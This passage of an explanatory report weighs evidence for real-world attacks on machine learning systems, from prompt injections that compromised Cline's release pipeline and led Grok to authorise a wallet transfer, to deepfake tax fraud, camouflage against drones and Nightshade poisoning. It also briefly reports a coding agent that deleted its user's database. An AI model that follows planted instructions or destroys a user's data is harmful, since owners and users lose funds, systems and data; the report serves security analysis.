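Neither Cline nor Khan has identified the culprit. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a timeline based on public GitHub records, shows that an account named "glthub-actions", with an "l" in place of the "i", opened and closed several test reports on January 31. Cline's nightly releases began to fail in unusual ways the same day, and Khan noticed signs of tampering that resembled the effects of a tool he had published. On February 10, an anonymous person emailed him claiming to have working Cline credentials.

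The evidence that the attack began with a hidden instruction is strong but circumstantial. Khan wrote that the attacker's starting point was unclear but called the AI system "the most obvious path". Later accounts are more definite. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a blog's claim that the attacker got the credential by planting an instruction in an issue title. The blog's figure of 4,000 is a count of downloads, which may exceed the number of machines because one developer or automated system can download the same package several times.

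Cline confirmed the unauthorised release and reported that nobody had taken any user data. It described OpenClaw as a legitimate program that posed no security risk, while the blog quoted by LWN emphasised that OpenClaw had full access to the user's system. Cline had a reason to play the incident down, but it compared the altered package with the previous version and found only one change besides the version number, the added command to install OpenClaw. The known harm was unwanted software on an unknown number of computers and the work of removing it. The attacker could have used the same credential to distribute real malware.

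If the attacker did use the AI system, the attack required the model's error, but it also depended on the permission to run commands, the shared files, five weeks of unanswered warnings and the mistake with the credential. Even after the model had made its error, Cline could have prevented the February release by deleting the right credential. The AI Incident Database has collected the main accounts.

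### The wallet that took orders from a chatbot

The clearest financial loss occurred on May 4, 2026, and involved Bankr, a service that handles cryptocurrency for users of the social network X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every account that interacts with it, and one of those accounts belonged to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Bankr's founder said that whoever controlled an X account also controlled its wallet, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. The posts on Grok's account were written by a language model that answers strangers.

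Before the theft, Grok's wallet acquired a digital membership token that seems to have let it handle larger sums or more kinds of transfer. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describes the token as a gift from the attacker. The attacker then posted a coded message that led Grok to authorise a transfer, and Bankr sent the attacker 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an automatically generated entry in its incident monitor, values the DRB at $150,000 to $200,000.

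Most accounts describe the message as Morse code, but the attacker deleted it, and Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* reports that nobody has recovered the exact text. Without that text, no one can check what Grok was asked to do or how obvious the trick was.

Bankr's founder confirmed the theft and later said about 80% of the funds had come back, with the rest in dispute. At the reported values, the disputed funds would be worth $30,000 to $40,000. It is less clear who bore the loss, since Bankr had created the wallet automatically and nobody at xAI administered it.

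The model's error mattered more here than in the Cline case, because the thief didn't have to steal a password or key. But Grok's answer was dangerous only because Bankr treated it as an order from the wallet's owner. Requiring a person to approve large transfers would have stopped the theft without any improvement in Grok. The available accounts describe one theft by one attacker, not a coordinated series.

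### Manuscripts, job applications and recommendations

Some academics hide requests for praise in their manuscripts in case a reviewer gives the paper to a language model. Unit 42 classes this practice, along with "hire me" messages in résumés, as low-impact manipulation, which it says made up most real cases before its own findings. Khodayari and colleagues found 502 instructions on 85 hosts demanding positive reviews of various kinds, and 48 on 23 hosts promoting job candidates.

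In such cases, the loss would be a publication or job going to the wrong person. Confirming such a loss would require evidence that a model followed the hidden instruction and that the decision depended on its answer. Neither Unit 42 nor Khodayari and colleagues document such a case. These losses could go unnoticed because a rejected applicant would be unlikely to learn that a rival had hidden a sentence in a résumé.

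Businesses have a steadier incentive to influence what AI assistants recommend. Khodayari and colleagues counted 1,040 instructions promoting products or content from 35 hosts, which suggests that a few sites use them heavily. Google found one elaborate example that marketing software seemed to have generated automatically, so some companies may be planting instructions as a routine part of search promotion.

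Fraudsters use the same method. Unit 42 found a site imitating a betting company, with a message to AI systems in its footer claiming that the site was the only trustworthy official source. The message was visible, but few people would scroll down far enough to read it. An AI assistant might have sent gamblers to the fake site, but Unit 42 reports no victims.

### Google's forecast

Google expects hidden instructions to become more common and more sophisticated, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers can now use agents of their own to do some of the work. In the past, it says, attackers regarded the technique as exotic, and a model that followed an instruction often couldn't carry out the harmful action reliably.

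The later evidence partly supports this. Google's scan found mostly experiments and pranks, while the cases Zscaler published in July combined hidden instructions with search manipulation and a way to collect payment. The market Proofpoint observed is another sign of falling costs.

More attempts may not cause proportionally more losses, though. In Khodayari and colleagues' trials, small models followed planted instructions several times as often as the commercial ones, so replacing weak models could reduce the success of crude attacks. But capable models can also be vulnerable. In Khan's tests, the model that followed his text every time was one of Anthropic's most capable when Cline adopted it. Companies may also give better models more authority, which would make each failure more harmful.

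Of the pages that Khodayari and colleagues could trace back a year, two-thirds already contained hidden instructions at that time, so a growing total may include a lot of old text that nobody has removed. Google plans a separate study of social media, where Grok's attacker posted the instruction used to empty the wallet.

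## Incident databases and fraud cases

Incident databases record thefts like the one from Grok's wallet, so they are an obvious place to look for attacks with adversarial examples. The two most relevant are the AI Incident Database, which collects accounts of harm involving AI, and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that is run by the American non-profit MITRE. ATLAS includes one large fraud, a tax scheme in China, that fooled a deployed model, along with many cases in which the only attackers were researchers.

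### Searching the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database covers "harms or near harms realized in the real world" by AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, typically a news article, and editors group reports about the same event into one numbered incident.

In August 2022, when the database held over 1,600 reports, Apruzzese and colleagues found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Even if all eight described separate attacks, they would make up only 0.5% of the reports.

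Keyword searches can miss real attacks, because a journalist writing about a fooled camera would be more likely to use "tricked" than "evasion". They can also return articles that mention adversarial machine learning without describing an attack on anyone. For instance, the database's press report on the Cylance bypass is about researchers who tested their own machines.

The database has also grown since then, and its report numbers have passed 7,000, more than four times the 2022 total. Booth (2026) writes in TIME that reported incidents grew 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The AI Incident Database's *Report 7027* (2026) concerns a coding agent that reportedly deleted its user's database, with no attacker involved.

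Some of the growth comes from where the editors choose to look. In *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), one editor describes concentrated searches of Balkan news sources for incidents the database had missed. The 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 included a cluster from Kosovo and a number involving autonomous vehicles, and Atherton warns that the editorial process can produce such clusters. A sudden rise in one kind of attack could therefore be due only to an editor searching for it.

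The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts the database's incidents by type of risk and attributes 426 of them (35%) to malicious actors. Of those 426, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and the tracker reports that few recent ones were cyberattacks. A language model did the sorting, so individual labels may be wrong. The categories are also too broad to show how many incidents were attacks on machine learning systems, since a deepfake that fools a person and one that fools a bank's face check can both count as fraud.

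Companies may prefer not to publicise attacks on their models. In September 2024, MITRE (2024) launched a separate site for sharing AI incidents. According to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, companies can use it to report attacks confidentially, including "adversarial data injections". These reports may never reach a public database. There could therefore be more private cases than public ones, although the small number of public cases is not evidence that there are.

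### What counts as a case in ATLAS

MITRE designed ATLAS for defenders of AI systems, who need to know about an attack method before criminals use it. MITRE says the case studies in ATLAS come from "real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises". In a red-team exercise, people attack a system to find its weaknesses, usually with the owner's permission.

The catalogue labels each case "incident" or "exercise", as shown in PromptRiskDB's *AI Security Reference*, which republishes the data. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a grade was added for each attack technique in September 2025: "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it.

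Other people tend to omit these distinctions when they describe the catalogue. EC-Council (2026), a company that trains security staff, described all 57 case studies in ATLAS in August 2026 as "real-world". *MITRE ATLAS*, from the training site CyberDefenders, calls them "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals." Yet in one of them, which PromptRiskDB republished as *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, MITRE's own red team attacked a commercial face identification service.

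The mixture goes back to the forerunner of ATLAS, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix of 2020. Its *Case Studies Page* presented 11 cases as evidence that attacks "are being seen in-the-wild". They divide as follows:

| Kind | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Research exercises | 5 | Copying the language model GPT-2; copying translation services; two Microsoft tests of its own services; MITRE's face identification test |
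| Disclosures | 3 | Cylance; Proofpoint; a data leak at the face recognition company Clearview AI |
| Malicious incidents | 3 | Microsoft's chatbot Tay; VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files; the Chinese tax fraud |

In two of the three malicious incidents, the attackers corrupted the data a system learned from. For example, Twitter users taught Tay to post offensive messages. Only the tax fraud involved fooling a model that was already trained.

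ATLAS grew from 33 case studies in September 2025 to 57 eleven months later. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 20 new case studies from a project that expanded the catalogue's coverage of language models and AI agents, so the growth doesn't mean that attacks on classifiers have become more common.

A case can be labeled an "incident" even if nobody fooled a model. One example is the December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a library for building machine learning software. The attacker planted a malicious package that developers installed, which is an ordinary software attack, though the targets worked on AI.

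### Six objections to eight famous cases

Raff and colleagues checked how many attacks described as real-world actually were. They took most of their cases from ATLAS, excluding any that lacked a detailed second source or, like Tay, relied only on human effort. They then added some well-known research papers, for a total of eight cases. To count as real-world, an attack had to take place outside academia and involve malicious intent.

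They looked for six possible problems:

1. The attacker would have to ignore an easier way of achieving the same thing.
2. The attack would not give a real attacker what they wanted.
3. The defender could largely prevent it with existing methods that have nothing to do with machine learning.
4. The attack took place in a purely academic setting, with selected data and no complete system.
5. Academics attacked a real or realistic system without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to.
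6. The case was only a disclosure, with no confirmed criminal use.

| Case | Problems |
|---|---|
| Adding harmless text to malware (Cylance) | Disclosure |
| Copying a spam filter from leaked scores (Proofpoint) | No benefit to attacker; disclosure |
| Leaked face recognition code and data | Disclosure |
| Copying a translation service | No benefit to attacker; academic setting; no malice |
| Sticker on a hat | Easier alternative; no benefit to attacker; academic setting |
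| Sound that fools a speaker recognition system | No benefit to attacker; preventable by other means; academic setting |
| Chinese tax fraud | Preventable by other means |
| Bing copying Google's search results | None |

There are specific reasons to doubt that an attacker would benefit. Researchers copied a translation service for only one pair of languages, and Raff and colleagues estimate that copying a whole commercial service would require repeating the attack over 5,000 times. The attack on speaker recognition seemed to need a room of known size and a set distance from the microphone. The sticker on the hat is conspicuous, so any human observer would see that the wearer has something to hide. This last reason is debatable, because somebody passing an unattended camera might not mind looking odd.

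The one case without any of the six problems is Google's 2011 accusation that Microsoft tracked people's searches and used them to copy Google's results. Microsoft denied copying in the way Google described. The case was not an attack on a model, and Raff and colleagues note that neither side needed machine learning. The cases of the leaked code and the copied translation service don't involve evasive inputs either. The screening tests whether an attack was realistic, so a case can pass even if no model made a mistake.

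The only objection to counting the tax fraud is that ordinary security could have stopped it. Raff and colleagues suggest fingerprints or, better, registration in person followed by a cryptographic key for signing. This is a good argument against spending money on a robust model, which is the main subject of their paper, but it is no reason to discount the fraud, because the theft still happened. Of the eight cases, the tax fraud is therefore the only one in which criminals are known to have fooled a deployed model.

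### The tax-invoice fraud

According to AVID (2023), two people in China began the scheme in 2018, targeting the face recognition service of Shanghai's tax office. The service was supposed to confirm the identity of anyone logging in to the tax system. It had to match the face to the right identity and check for liveness, meaning that a living person was in front of the camera and not a photograph.

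*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how the pair got past the tax office's face recognition service. They obtained high-definition photographs of other people and used a deepfake app to animate the faces, so that each appeared to be responding to the system. They then ran the tax office's software on a modified phone that bypassed its own camera and fed the video directly to the service, which accepted it as a live person.

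After passing as other people, the fraudsters used a shell company to issue false invoices through the tax system. The ATLAS record, as republished by PromptRiskDB, begins with preparatory steps, such as setting up the false camera, and ends with "Evade AI Model" and "Financial Harm".

According to AVID's entry, the pair collected $77 million after sending invoices to supposed clients. Raff and colleagues, citing a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* article, give the same figure but write that the pair obtained the money by invoicing the government.

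If $77 million was instead the total value written on the invoices, the loss was probably smaller. Where businesses can deduct the tax on their purchases, a false invoice lets them claim tax that nobody paid. At a tax rate of 13%, for example, false purchases of $77 million would support claims of about $10 million, which would still be significant harm.

The fraud's appearance in several databases adds little to the evidence, because these entries repeat one account. AVID's entry is marked as an ATLAS case study and credits a security team at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. PromptRiskDB republishes the same ATLAS record.

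### A fooled model without a perturbation

AVID lists the fraud under "Adversarial Example". The label is right in the broad sense, because the pair altered photographs so that a model would mistake them for a living person. The two also coordinated the attack, using the same tools over a period of time for one purpose, and the tax office was relying on the system they attacked.

The fraud fits the narrow sense less easily. A deepfake app computes its output, possibly with a neural network, but it is designed to produce a convincing moving face, not to make another model err. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the fraudsters adjusted their videos using the tax office's model or a substitute for it. They could have made the same videos without knowing that a machine would check them.

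The face matcher may have worked correctly, since the face in the video and the identity on file did belong to the same person. The error was in accepting that the person was alive and present. The false camera helped cause this error because the video no longer had to show what was in front of the phone.

The fraud counts as an adversarial example under the broad definition, which depends on the attacker's intention and the model's error and does not require that a human would do better. Criminals who send a face check an animated photograph, like those who send a filter a disguised advert, are supplying an input designed to get the wrong answer. One could object that the fraud is merely forgery, because a good deepfake might have deceived a human clerk as well, whereas the panda picture is interesting because a person can see that the model is wrong.

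Eykholt and colleagues call the fraud "more of a brute-force attack" but still count it as a real case of adversarial evasion. They infer that the app let the pair try as often as they liked without a penalty. The pair may have simply tried one video after another, which would be guesswork. It would have been a black-box attack if they had used software to adjust each video according to the last result, but there is no evidence that they did.

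In either case, a limit on attempts would have made the fraud harder. Eykholt and colleagues compare this with websites that lock an account after too many wrong passwords. In an experiment on an image classifier trained to resist attacks, they added a monitor that flagged suspiciously similar queries among the last 50. Two standard attacks had each succeeded in all 100 trials without the monitor, but it detected the attacker before the attack succeeded in 93 trials of one and 87 of the other. An attacker who sent unrelated pictures between the real attempts did better but needed more queries. Fraudsters who submit a different face each time might also evade such a monitor, so a simple limit on attempts per phone or account would probably suit a tax office better.

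### Other attacks on face verification

Banks and other companies now use face checks to open accounts remotely, which gives criminals many more targets. The general method is called camera injection. Fraudsters replace the camera's picture with a recording, a live face swap or an entirely invented video, according to the trade publication Biometric Update.

In one documented case, fraudsters in Hong Kong used deepfakes in loan applications. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online tracker, dates the case to August 2023 and grades the evidence "confirmed". The grade refers to whether the criminals used AI, not to how much the lenders lost. The tax fraud is still the case that most clearly links a fooled face check to a large sum of money, although there are doubts about what that sum represents.

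The losses from such frauds may be hard to identify. A loan taken out in a stranger's name can look like any other identity theft, or like an ordinary default. The lender could attribute the loss to a fooled model only if it had kept the video from the application, noticed that it was fake, and established that the face check, rather than a careless employee, had let the application through.

Many of the best-known deepfake frauds don't count as attacks on machine learning systems because they deceived people instead. The tracker includes a January 2024 case in which criminals used a fake video call to defraud the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong. The targeted employees believed they were talking to colleagues. The fraud didn't depend on a classifier accepting the video, so the money lost in such cases doesn't measure the harm from evasive inputs. The masks and wigs on NIST's list are a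 closer match, since their wearers were trying to get past an identity check.

MITRE added a case study on remote identity checks to ATLAS in December 2025. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes how the red team of iProov, a biometrics company, used widely available face-swap tools and a virtual camera to pass liveness checks and verify a false identity in a test environment. The method is much like that of the tax fraudsters. The test caused no losses, but it shows that the technique still worked seven years after the tax fraud began.

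### How demonstrations become incidents

Some publications present research as if it were a record of crime. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks*, a survey of the field, include a section called "Notable Attack Incidents". It has six entries, and in all six the attackers were researchers:

- In 2019, they made a model accept a fraudulent card transaction.
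- In 2020, they got a chatbot to produce offensive replies.
- In 2021 and 2022, they made a driving system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.
- In 2022, they got spam past a filter.
- Also in 2022, they made a self-driving car's image classifier misread a traffic sign.
- In the same year, they got voice assistants to obey disguised commands.

The entries disclose this with phrases such as "researchers demonstrated", and the one on stop signs adds that no real accidents had followed, but the heading is still misleading. Elsewhere the survey describes "one recent incident" in which a laser beam made an autonomous car fail to recognise a trolleybus and road signs. The work it cites is research on laser attacks, but a reader who saw only the survey's description could reasonably think the incident had happened on a public road.

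An article in VentureBeat has the same problem in a section called "Attacks in the wild". Its first example is a 3D-printed toy turtle whose surface pattern made a Google model classify it as a rifle. The section then lists an altered picture of a dog, patterned glasses and clothing, and disguised voice commands, all from research. Its only example of malicious outsiders attacking a product is Tay, a chatbot whose attackers used ordinary messages to influence what it learned.

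Newer lists of AI security problems also include demonstrations alongside real events. PointGuard AI, which sells AI security products, gives severity scores to both in its *AI Security Incident Tracker*. An August 2026 entry on browser agents that follow hidden instructions has a score of 7.3, although its description refers to "demonstrations" of data theft and account takeover. A dataset called *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026) contains 7,725 "real-world and research incidents", so quoting the total as a count of real attacks would greatly exaggerate their number.

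The OECD's incident monitor handles this better by using "incident" for events that led to harm and "hazard" for events that plausibly could. When OpenAI warned that hidden instructions might remain a lasting problem for AI browsers, the monitor classified the news as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm (OECD, *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI*, 2025). Under the same rule, the turtle and all six of the survey's "incidents" would be hazards at most.

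### Attacks that use AI as a tool

The number of cyberattacks involving AI has risen sharply, but this is not evidence about adversarial examples. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 289 attacks between January 2023 and November 17, 2026 in which the attackers used AI or probably did. There were five in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026.

In most of these, AI helped the attacker write malware, compose phishing messages, imitate a voice or find a way into a network. The victim might be a company that uses no machine learning. An adversarial example instead targets the victim's own model and depends on that model making a mistake. A few cases fit both descriptions, such as the Hong Kong loan applications, where fraudsters used one AI system to fool another, but the total of 289 doesn't show how many such cases there are.

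The tracker's evidence is fairly good for its own subject. It grades 146 of its 289 attacks as confirmed, 110 as strongly supported and 33 as suspected, but only 57 have sources from two or more independent publishers. By the tracker's own account, its counts reflect what people noticed and wrote up, so some of the increase since 2023 may come from closer attention.

Anthropic studied people who used its models for cyberattacks and found that the share it rated as medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% in under a year. The ratings describe what the attackers were doing, not how much damage they caused.

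AI-assisted attacks also leave more evidence for investigators than evasive inputs do. When a criminal uses a commercial language model, the provider may have a log of every request, and malware that calls such a model contains the code to do so. Somebody who computes a perturbation on a downloaded model leaves no such log. If the attack works, the victim has only a file, picture or video that its own system classified as harmless. Computed attacks would therefore be harder to find even if criminals used both kinds equally often, so the difference between 289 cases and almost none doesn't directly measure how often each occurs.

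## Cases from war, protest and self-protection

Soldiers who paint their trucks, artists who alter their pictures and protesters who stop driverless cars act in public, so their cases are easier to find than those of fraudsters, who try to keep it secret when they fool a model. Artists have used computed perturbations far more widely than any criminals are known to have done, but nobody has demonstrated an effect on a commercial product. The military measures look more like guesswork, and no published measurements show whether they have worked.

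### Tyres on Russian bombers

In August 2023, satellite pictures of Engels-2, a Russian airbase about 300 miles from Ukraine, showed strategic bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Tyres later appeared on other types of aircraft and at other bases. DroneXL (2024), citing The Barents Observer, reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of the Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle.

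Some observers thought the tyres were a crude shield against small drones, while others thought they were meant to confuse missiles. The Storm Shadow missile, which Britain had supplied to Ukraine, finds its target in the last part of its flight by comparing the view from an infrared camera with stored images. Jamming the missile's radio signals doesn't affect this comparison, but changing what the target looks like might.

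The second explanation is now often presented as settled, based on The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024). The article reports that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, had confirmed it. She said in a public discussion about AI that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

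Moore called this a "classic unclassified example". In the words quoted, she didn't mention Russia or describe a strike that had missed, and her command was responsible for the Middle East, not Ukraine. Business Insider reported the remark more cautiously, as saying that tyres can confuse weapons. Her remark is good evidence that a well-placed official believed the trick could work on some models. It is much weaker evidence of what Russia intended, and it gives no evidence of whether the trick worked.

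Russia has not explained the tyres, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*. They did not save the bombers in June 2025, when Ukraine launched small drones from lorries parked near several airbases, but that attack barely tests the theory because it didn't use image-matching missiles. A proper test would compare missiles fired at covered and uncovered aircraft, and neither army has a reason to publish the results.

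Even if the tyres worked, they might not be adversarial examples. A missile that compares a picture with a stored library doesn't necessarily use machine learning. If it does, the tyres are adversarial examples in the broad sense, though there is no evidence that anyone computed where to put them.

Russia has also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2 and blacked out parts of its Black Sea warships with paint that suppresses infrared. The War Zone inferred that the ship paint was "very likely" a defence against Storm Shadow, because the paint appeared at about the time Ukraine began using the missile. This is reasonable, but the timing doesn't prove it.

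### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, pictures began to circulate of Russian military trucks painted in bold white patterns, some like zebra stripes and others like swirling leaves. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes patterns that cover most of the vehicle, including the wheels. They resemble the "dazzle" paint that the British navy adopted in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

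The presumed target is the software on Ukrainian drones, especially the American-made Hornet, which attacks supply routes far behind the front. The thousands of labelled pictures used to train a model to recognise trucks probably include no striped ones. If the model's confidence falls below the drone's threshold for reporting a target, the truck goes undetected. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning outside the range of examples the model learned from.

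The painters don't need to compute a gradient, because the truck only has to look unfamiliar. They may have tested their patterns on a model, but no available account suggests they did, so the trucks are at most evasive inputs.

People on both sides doubt that the paint works. A pro-Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) thought it unlikely to affect modern algorithms. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, promised to hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as." He gave no figures, and he probably would not have told Russia if the paint had been causing him trouble.

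Despite its title, Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from Humphreys' laboratory, contains only his explanation of why such paint could work and his warning that it would not work for long. Newdick's view that the effect "remains to be seen" fits the evidence better.

Paint may do little against a thermal camera, which detects the heat of an engine, and Ukrainian drones reportedly carry both thermal and ordinary cameras. Anyone watching the video would also find a striped truck easier to spot than a green one. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, told Radio Free Europe that strikes are "always authorized by a human", according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*.

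The paint can still be useful when a human approves the targets. One operator can supervise several Hornets, which pick out possible targets for the operator to confirm or change. If the model never picks out the truck, the operator may never look at it. Newdick therefore thinks the paint is meant to work while the drone is searching and has little value once a person has seen the vehicle.

The experts Chapple interviewed for *Zebra Trucks* expected any advantage from a vivid pattern to be short-lived, because developers can retrain a model on pictures of the new paint. Humphreys estimated that this would take thousands of images. After that, the stripes could even help the drone, since hardly anything else on a battlefield looks like them. The painters can then change the pattern again, a cycle that had worried Moore. She argued that if retraining takes six months and the enemy can put something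 else on the wings the next day, the developers are doing a lot of work for very little gain.

### Decoys

Decoys have a more measurable effect, but most of them aren't aimed at machine vision. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes the cheap unarmed drones that Russia mixes in with armed ones. These decoys, some made of foam and others of wood, carry a lens that reflects radar strongly enough to make them look like a real threat. Maurin cites media reports that they made up half of the drones in Russian attacks.

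Each decoy costs less than $10,000, so a defender who fires a $500,000 missile at one spends at least 50 times as much as the attacker. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, so a defender who uses it instead can spend less than the attacker. Missiles wasted on decoys are a serious economic harm from organised deception, but a person reading a radar screen can make the same mistake as a model, and the cost figures don't show whether a person or a model ordered the shot.

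In October 2026, Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that develops decoys, recommended designing them to mislead the whole automated chain that detects and classifies targets. He added that the effect on classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". On December 2, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* described dummy weapons that Russian troops had left in view near better-hidden real ones to deceive human drone operators.

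### How Glaze and Nightshade work

Artists object to companies training image generators on pictures collected from the web, often without permission. Anyone can then train a generator further on one artist's work to imitate that artist's style. Researchers at the University of Chicago released two free programs, Glaze and Nightshade, that alter a picture before the artist posts it.

Both depend on a computed perturbation. An image generator uses a feature extractor, F, which turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content and style. Given the artist's picture x and a different picture t, the program looks for a change d that minimises

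distance between F(x + d) and F(t),

while keeping d small enough that people will hardly notice it. To a person, the altered picture still looks like x. To the feature extractor, it looks more like t.

Glaze uses a version of the same picture in another style as t, so that a generator trained on the results learns the wrong style. Nightshade uses a picture of something else. For example, it might alter pictures of dogs so that their features resemble those of cats. The pictures are still captioned "dog", so a generator trained on enough of them will draw a cat when somebody asks for a dog.

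Earlier attacks of this kind typically needed to corrupt nearly 20% of the training data, which would be impractical with billions of pictures. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, noticed that only a few thousand of those pictures are likely to concern any one subject. By targeting a single subject, they could corrupt a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion with fewer than 100 altered pictures.

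Nightshade acts on training data, so it has no effect on a generator that has already been trained unless the company collects the altered pictures and trains it again. The panda picture, by contrast, fooled a finished classifier. Researchers call Nightshade's method data poisoning and usually treat it separately from evasion, though the changes to the pictures are computed in much the same way.

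Glaze is harder to classify. It mostly works through training too, but *Glaze* (2023) also reports a test in which the tool disrupted imitation by PEZ, a method that searches for a text prompt to reproduce the look of a single picture without retraining the generator. In that setting, a Glaze perturbation is an adversarial example in the narrow sense.

### Millions of downloads and no known damage

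Artists adopted the programs quickly. Glaze passed 740,000 downloads within about three months of its release in March 2023, and Nightshade had 250,000 in its first five days. Fu later put Nightshade's total at just under a million. By 2025 the two programs together had passed 8.8 million downloads, according to the project page of LightShed, a rival research project that tries to remove the alterations.

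Download counts don't measure how many people use a program regularly, or how many altered pictures have ended up in training data. An artist told Scientific American that altering a single picture can take hours. The programs also can't protect work that companies have already collected. Even so, many people are using shared tools towards one end, which makes this coordinated in the sense used here. It is also the clearest case of computed perturbations in wide use outside research.

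There is much less evidence of an effect. Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on models they had trained or updated themselves. Neither they nor the later researchers who attacked the programs report that Nightshade has made a commercial generator worse. Customers would presumably notice if a generator began drawing cats when asked for dogs, even if its developer kept quiet about the problem.

A developer can also remove the alterations. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used the public programs to make their own altered pictures and trained a model to recognise the patterns. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains how the removal works. The model estimates what pattern was added to a picture. This estimate is nearly blank for a clean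 picture. If it contains enough detail, the software flags the picture as altered and subtracts the estimate from it. This is possible because the programs' changes are more regular than the pictures underneath.

LightShed has to learn what each kind of alteration looks like. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that it failed to remove the changes made by Mist, another protection program, but that ordinary image models could remove such changes without special training. In a survey, most participants thought GPT-4o's results suited the subject better than LightShed's in 87% to 100% of the pairs they compared.

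These results are bad news for an artist who wants to damage a generator. They are less damaging to the aim that Ben Zhao, who leads the Chicago group, described to Scientific American. He hoped to make unlicensed pictures so troublesome to use that companies would rather pay for them. If cleaning a picture cost one cent, cleaning a billion would cost $10 million, which a large company could afford, and a detector would let it clean only the altered ones. The company could also discard the altered pictures, which would give the artist what they wanted.

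Some critics compare Nightshade to illegal hacking, as Breen reports in *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models*. A company that had to clean its data or retrain a model because of Nightshade would lose money, and that could count as harm even if the company had taken the pictures without permission. No such loss has been documented so far.

### Patterns for licence-plate readers

Automatic licence-plate readers photograph passing cars and turn the plates into searchable text. Police use them to find stolen cars, and privacy campaigners object that they also record where everyone else has been. In 2019 the designer Kate Rose began selling clothes covered in pictures of licence plates, to fill the readers' records with false entries. More recently, the musician Benn Jordan demonstrated patterns he had computed to confuse plate-reading software while leaving the number legible to people.

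Only Jordan's patterns are adversarial examples in the narrow sense. Rose's clothes may work even when the software reads the characters printed on them correctly, because it still wrongly records them as a car. Neither project has published figures for how many people use its designs on the road or how many records the designs have spoiled.

Florida tightened its rules on October 1, 2025, making it a crime to put a coating, cover or other material on a license plate that interferes with a camera's ability to record it, with a penalty of up to 60 days in jail. The wording is broad enough to include computed patterns, but it also covers tinted plastic and reflective spray, which drivers used to avoid tolls and speeding fines long before computed patterns existed. The law is therefore not evidence that computed patterns had become a problem. Drivers who use one now risk arrest, though the pattern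 may not even work on the local cameras.

### Cones on driverless cars

The most effective disruption of this kind needed no computation. In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel published instructions for stopping Cruise and Waymo's driverless cars by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet. The car would sit with its hazard lights flashing until somebody removed the cone. The group timed its campaign to come before a state regulator decided whether the two companies could charge for rides throughout the city at any hour.

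This was a coordinated attack on a deployed system, and the group openly invited others to join in. Its videos show that the attack worked, although nobody has published a reliable count of the cars affected. The companies temporarily lost the use of those cars, and Cruise complained that the protests could cause congestion for residents. The campaign failed politically, as the regulator approved the expansion on August 10 by three votes to one.

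The cone may not have fooled any model. A car with an unexpected object on its bonnet has good reason to stop, as a cautious human driver would. If that is why the cars stopped, the protesters exploited a sensible safety rule, much like the researchers who stopped real cars with flat pictures of people. The cone would be an evasive input only if a model had misjudged it, for example by treating it as an obstacle in the road ahead.

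In assessing the threat, the distinction matters less than how cheap and easy the attack is. A cone found in the street is free, works on more than one company's cars and requires no knowledge of their models. Better training against computed perturbations would not have helped either company.

### Who is harmed when a weapon misses

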